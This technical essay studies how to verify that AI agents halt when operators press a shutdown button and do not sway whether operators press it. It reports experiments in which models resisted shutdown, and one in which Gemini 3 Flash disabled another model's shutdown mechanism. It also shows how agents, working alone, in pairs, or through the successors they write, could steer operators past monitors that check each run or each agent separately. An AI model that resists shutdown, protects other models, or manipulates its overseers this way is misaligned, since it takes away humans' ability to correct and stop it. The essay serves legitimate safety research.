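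The tactics were counted only for public policy, where they appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Both versions changed more beliefs than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. Across all topics, more manipulative behavior often didn't produce more influence. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs and actions.

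A reviewer who judged influence by counting manipulative tactics in transcripts would rate one version more than three times as manipulative as the other, yet their measured effects on policy beliefs were similar. Counting tactics can still be worthwhile, because people may object to manipulation even when it fails. But it only checks single runs, and in these trials it was a poor substitute for comparing outcomes.

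The choice of baseline also affected the results here. In the health studies, people who talked to the model when it had no instructions to manipulate them were less likely to strengthen their initial belief than people who read the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have been unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from a focus group. The figure therefore compares the model's influence with that of the cards, not with no influence at all.

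Results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference. A press rate measured with one company's operators may therefore poorly predict the rate at another company, even if both use the same agent.

These trials did not give participants a shutdown button. A direct test would ask operators to supervise an agent and stop it when its work was bad enough. The tester would fix the quality of the work, randomly decide whether the agent had an unfinished task, and compare how often operators stopped it in each case. Such a trial could include many different operators and measure the effect of the note alone by hiding everything else the agent did.

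### Monitoring after deployment

A company may prefer to watch for influence while operators do their ordinary work, but checking each run separately is not enough. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain et al., 2026) proves that, for a relational condition on what AI agents disclose, a monitor that checks single runs and never raises a false alarm detects no violations.

The monitor therefore has to keep records across runs. Finkbeiner describes two arrangements. In the first, a fixed number of runs proceed side by side and the monitor compares them at each step. In the second, runs arrive one after another, and the monitor stores each one to compare with later runs. The second arrangement fits an operator who reads one note after another.

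When operators act at random, however, comparing pairs would constantly raise false alarms. First, for example, would trigger one whenever the operator pressed the button for one fault and not for another. The monitor should instead count notes and presses separately for each combination of f and g. This requires a reliable record of g that the agent cannot falsify, and an independent check of whether the work was faulty.

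Even accurate counts can mislead, because nobody assigned g at random. Agents may have unfinished tasks more often on busy days, when operators are also in a hurry and press the button less often. First would then have a lower press rate when g = 1, even if its notes had no effect. The company can separate the two explanations by tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to give the agent an extra task.

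A monitor that applies a 5% test after every new note will raise a false alarm sooner or later, even if the two rates are equal. Methods for repeated testing keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, but they require stronger evidence, and usually more runs, before raising an alarm.

The delay may be the most serious practical limit. If one operator receives one faulty piece of work a week, it takes nearly eleven years to collect the 560 runs needed to tell a 10% press rate from a 4% one. A hundred operators could supply them in six weeks. But if presses are a hundred times rarer, those hundred operators would need almost twelve years to collect enough runs, and the company would probably have replaced the agent long before then.

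### Experiments on shutdown resistance

Experiments on shutdown resistance avoid most of these difficulties because they count acts of resistance, which are visible in a single run. The experimenters send every request themselves, as in the ShutdownMod trials, so they measure whether the model complies with a request, not whether it influences the request. They can reset the model between trials, and one log showing resistance is enough to refute the claim that it never resists.

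Thorstad considers a study of thirteen models by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) the most comprehensive of these experiments. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Adding an instruction to comply cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the experimenters made clear that it should shut down even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2% when they gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

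In a follow-up by a team at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions also explained how to shut down. They also complied when the team told them a more capable system would replace them.

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from these findings, because the tests used a single harmless task and most of the resistance came from one model. The last point is fair for the trials with an instruction to comply, but in the trials without one, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

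The follow-up suggests that the models were unsure which of two instructions took priority, which would explain their behavior without assuming they wanted to survive. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that stays on to finish its task has still failed to shut down, and operators can't count on having found the right wording in advance.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) covers a related dispute. Google DeepMind researchers found that scheming or sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when they removed language stressing the importance of the model's goal, which they said businesses almost never use. But Dawn Song, whose team studied whether models protect *other* models from shutdown, told Fortune that her team's prompts did not contain such language. In those experiments, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of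 another model with which it had a good history.

A rate of zero in any of these experiments still has a margin of error. If a model complies in all 300 independent trials, its true rate of resistance could be as high as 1%, since a model that resisted 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of complying in all 300.

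## Refinement, composition and successor programs

Engineers rarely deploy exactly the program they verified or tested. They fill in details that the design left open, connect the program to others, and eventually replace it, perhaps with a successor that the agent wrote itself. The guarantee that an agent halts when someone presses its button survives most of these changes. The guarantee that the agent does not influence the button is more fragile, because it depends on the whole set of runs, which each change alters.

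### Filling in the details

Programmers often begin with a loose specification and make it more precise step by step until a computer can run it. In Clarkson and Schneider's definition, one specification refines another if it permits only behavior that the other also permits. A refinement of a system can therefore drop some of the original's runs but can't add new ones.

Refinement preserves trace properties because it only removes runs, and the runs that remain still satisfy the property. A proof that a loose design satisfies HALT(1), which requires the agent to be off one step after a press, therefore applies to every program that refines the design. But if the refinement removes every run with a press, the program satisfies HALT(1) only vacuously.

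Refinement may not preserve a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that nondeterministically outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. It satisfies the policy that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret, since 0 and 1 are both possible whatever h is. A system that always outputs h is a refinement of it but violates the policy, because its output reveals the secret.

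The policy fails because it requires certain runs that refinement can remove. A hyperproperty is subset-closed if, whenever it holds for a system, it also holds for every system whose runs are a subset of that system's runs. Refinement preserves exactly these hyperproperties. They include all lifted trace properties and all hypersafety properties, and therefore button noninterference, which is a 2-safety condition.

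### A specification that leaves the order open

Generalized noninterference is a security policy for systems that can respond to the same input in several ways. In McLean's version, for any two runs of the system there must be a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public inputs and outputs of the other. For the button, this is essentially the weaker condition introduced earlier, that whatever can happen to the button under one private setting can also happen under the other:

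- **Generalized button noninterference:** for all runs t and t′ of the system, some run has the same g as t and the same f and button history as t′.

Suppose a specification called Open requires the note to report any fault on either the first or the last line, and leaves the choice to the programmer. If the operator reads only the first line, Open has six runs. When f = 0, there is one run for each value of g, and the operator does not press the button in either. When f = 1, there are two runs for each value of g, and the operator presses the button in only one of them. Open satisfies the generalized condition because the same outcomes are possible for g = 0 and g = 1.

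A programmer who implements Open has to decide, separately for g = 0 and g = 1, whether the program always lists faults first, always lists them last, or keeps both options. The table shows whether each of the nine resulting programs satisfies ordinary and generalized button noninterference.

| | g = 1: first | g = 1: last | g = 1: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **g = 0: first** | First: both | Switch: neither | neither |
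| **g = 0: last** | reversed Switch: neither | Last: both | neither |
| **g = 0: either** | neither | neither | Open: generalized only |

Switch keeps four of Open's six runs. It violates the generalized condition because a press is now possible only when g = 0. But Open permits all four runs, so a reviewer who compared Switch with the specification run by run would find nothing wrong.

The refinement would have preserved ordinary button noninterference, but Open never satisfied it, because two of Open's runs have f = 1 and g = 0 and the operator presses the button in only one of them. *Whither Programs as Specifications* (2019) describes this as a general difficulty. Programmers find it useful to leave choices open in the early stages, which makes it hard to find specifications that satisfy a subset-closed hyperproperty at every stage.

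Open satisfies button noninterference if one records the choice of order as an outside circumstance, d, and compares only runs with the same f and d. But a refinement could drop the runs where d is "last" and g = 0, and those where d is "first" and g = 1. What remains behaves like Switch yet still satisfies the condition, because no two runs with f = 1 and different values of g have the same d. To prevent this, the engineer would also have to require that every combination of f, g and d remain possible, as it would if a real coin toss determined d.

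Fixing the order in the specification avoids the problem but, as shown earlier, no set of permitted runs can allow both First and Last and exclude Switch. Kestrel's *Hyperproperties Project* instead makes the specification a set of permitted programs. Each refinement step removes programs from the set, so a program excluded at the start stays excluded. If the first specification is "every program that reports any fault and satisfies button noninterference", Switch is never in the set. However, comparing runs with the specification is no longer enough, and the programmers have to prove the hyperproperty itself at some stage.

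### Details that the specification leaves out

A real program also has features that its specification doesn't mention, such as how long it takes to write a note. According to *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019), a compiler that adds no new behavior preserves every subset-closed hyperproperty, including noninterference. But this guarantee covers only the inputs and outputs recorded in the runs. If the runs leave out timing, compilation could introduce a delay that depends on g, and an operator with a clock might notice it.

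*Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) gives an example of a program with several threads, where a scheduler decides which thread acts next. The program uses a stack, a simple data store, whose operations each happen in a single step. No scheduler can guarantee that either of two public variables will equal a secret one. Replacing the stack with one whose operations can overlap removes this protection, even though the new stack refines the old one. The paper proposes a stricter kind of refinement that preserves hyperproperties.

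### Combining agents

Two agents can jointly influence the button even if neither does so alone. Suppose a writer decides whether a fault goes first or last in the note, and a typesetter decides whether to print it in normal or small type. The operator now skims the whole note and misses a fault only if it is both last and in small type. Both agents can see g. When g = 0, the writer lists faults first and the typesetter prints them in normal type. When g = 1, the writer lists them last and the typesetter prints them in small type.

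The table shows what happens when f = 1 and each agent works with various partners:

| Writer | Typesetter | Press when g = 0 | Press when g = 1 | Button noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| follows g | always normal | yes | yes | holds |
| always first | follows g | yes | yes | holds |
| follows g | follows g | yes | no | fails |
| follows g | always small | yes | no | fails |
| always last | follows g | yes | no | fails |

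An inspector who tested each agent with a harmless partner, as in the top two rows, would pass both. But together the two agents steer the operator just as Switch does, and neither needs information about what the other is doing.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a similar result about capabilities. If a forbidden capability requires two others, and each of two agents has a different one, neither agent can reach it alone but the pair can. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades, but also measures how common they are. Of 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests that joint effects are common when AI systems use many tools, but not that they are often harmful. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*,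 also conclude that agents provably safe alone can be unsafe in a group.

Better component design can fix the problem for the button, although Spera argues that it cannot. The bottom two rows of the table show that each agent fails with at least one partner that ignores g. A stricter test would require each agent's contribution to the note to be the same for both values of g. If both agents pass this test, the finished note can't depend on g, so an operator who sees only the note can't respond to g.

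Components are harder to certify separately when they make unpredictable choices and respond to each other. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes restrictiveness, a condition that a combined system satisfies whenever all its parts do. Generalized noninterference is a weaker condition, and a combined system can fail it even when all its parts satisfy it, as McCullough showed with a pair of machines that McLean analyses.

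Two machines each handle secret requests. After a public command to cancel, a machine may output "nothing to cancel" if it has no request in progress. On its own, either machine can finish its requests in time, so this output is possible whatever the secret requests were. But when the machines pass each request back and forth, one of them always has it in progress, so they can never both output "nothing to cancel".

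McLean works out the probabilities for machines that are fast enough to finish any request before the command arrives, and that then announce "nothing to cancel" half the time. Both machines make this announcement 25% of the time when there is no secret request, but they never both make it when a request is circulating between them. A secret request would therefore prevent an operator who pressed a button only after hearing both announcements from ever pressing it, although neither machine reveals anything alone.

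McLean attributes the failure of generalized noninterference under composition to feedback. The property holds when one system only passes its output to the next, but it can fail when the second also sends output back. Zakinthinos and Lee proved that noninterference is composable without feedback and gave a method of composition that preserves it with feedback. Feedback loops arise when AI agents assign each other work and read the results, and when an operator replies to an agent's notes.

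Many practical security tools enforce a condition that ignores leaks caused by a program failing to make progress. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, by Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, shows that two programs can each satisfy this condition and still be insecure when they run side by side. Suppose one agent sends a daily all-clear when g = 0 but gets stuck and sends nothing when g = 1, which the condition permits. A second agent has a clock and no access to g, and it alerts the operator whenever the all-clear is missing. The operator then gets an alert exactly when g = 1.

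### Checking a successor

A successor is usually meant to do more than the program it replaces, so it is rarely a refinement, and guarantees don't carry over automatically. Soares and colleagues' fourth desideratum covers only whether successors obey shutdown commands, not whether they influence the button. Their general description of corrigibility is broader, since it requires new agents to be corrigible too, and so not to manipulate the programmers. Thorstad sets this requirement aside as a separate problem.

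For halting, it works well to have people check each successor before they let it run, so that nobody has to trust the old agent's judgment about it. An inspector can check an invariant from the successor's code, as in the proof for the looping agent, and the result holds regardless of who wrote the code or why. Franco and Gershenson prove that any algorithm that labels every agent safe or unsafe mislabels some agent, but the inspector can refuse a successor that comes without a proof, as with any other program.

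The check has to cover one program starting another. Suppose each program halts within k steps of a press, or within k steps of its own start if the button is already down. If each one launches a successor just before it halts, every program meets its deadline, yet some program is always running. The inspector can prevent this by letting a program launch a successor only in a step where it has looked at the button and found it up. Then no launch can come after a press, and every program running at the time of the press halts within k steps.

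Checking successors one at a time is not enough to establish non-influence. Suppose an agent writes First as its successor when g = 0 and Last when g = 1, and the successor inherits the unfinished task. First and Last both satisfy button noninterference, so either one passes inspection. But the successors' runs over both values of g are exactly the runs of Switch. To find the influence, the inspector has to treat the agent and its successor as one program and check whether g affects the choice between First and Last. Individual checks are enough for halting, because if every approved successor halts when someone presses the button, it doesn't matter which one the agent picks.

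An old proof of non-influence may also no longer apply if the operators' reading habits have changed. Reusing an earlier program as a successor would then require a new study of the operators, even if the code were the same.

Some researchers try to make agents themselves pass on the right features to the programs they create. Nayebi requires every program that an agent creates to meet the agent's own safety conditions, including this requirement for any programs it creates in turn. To ensure this, the agent copies its safety scores into each new program. But identical scores don't guarantee non-influence if they ignore the order of true statements, as Nayebi's truthfulness score does.

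*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) changes an agent's goal so that the agent has no incentive to resist updates or shutdown, and adds a penalty for creating agents whose goals lack this feature. The penalty is larger than anything the agent could gain by creating one. Soares and colleagues left open how much an agent should give up to preserve shutdown behavior, and the penalty partly answers that question. They warned that an agent required to preserve it no matter what might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Hudson's agent has nothing to check, because the model assumes a known list of the actions that create the wrong kind of successor, though outside the model someone would have to write that list.

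As with causal indifference, removing the incentive does not rule out all influence. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may still prevent its own shutdown as an unintended side effect.

### Drift over generations

With real operators, an inspector has to allow some difference in press rates between an agent and its successor. Suppose each generation may change the probability that operators press the button for faulty work by up to one percentage point. Over twenty generations, that probability could fall from 30% to 10%, even though every generation passed its check. Requiring each generation to match its predecessor exactly would prevent this, because the last would then match the first.

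Nayebi models gradual loss of control with a meter that runs from 0, where humans have full control, to 1, where they have none. In each round, the agent's move must not raise the expected reading more than doing nothing would. This rule has no per-round tolerance that could add up, but random fluctuations still can. If the agent commits none of the other safety failures, the probability that the meter passes a level λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For a level of 0.9 and 20 rounds, the bound is 98%, so it rules out very little. The meter also depends on the designer's rating of each action's risk. If the designer rates the order of lines in a note as harmless, the meter won't register Switch's influence.

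A fixed baseline prevents the drift. If every generation must stay within 0.01 of the original agent's press rate, the twentieth must meet the same limit as the second, and any two generations differ by at most 0.02. Halving the allowance with each generation would also keep the total drift below 0.02, but each halving roughly quadruples the number of runs the test needs.

Comparing each version with the original also makes accumulated drift easier to detect. By the sample-size formula used earlier for press rates, distinguishing 30% from 29% takes about 32,600 runs per group, while distinguishing 30% from 10% takes only 59. A company that tests each version only against the previous one could easily miss every small change, even though a small trial against the original would reveal the total change.

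To use a fixed baseline, the company has to keep the original agent working and test it and the new agent with today's operators. If it compared the new agent with press rates recorded years ago, it could mistake a change in the operators for a change in the agent. The company will also want to replace the baseline when it deliberately improves how agents report faults. Each replacement allows a further shift, so if the company resets the baseline with every release, it is again comparing each generation only with its predecessor.
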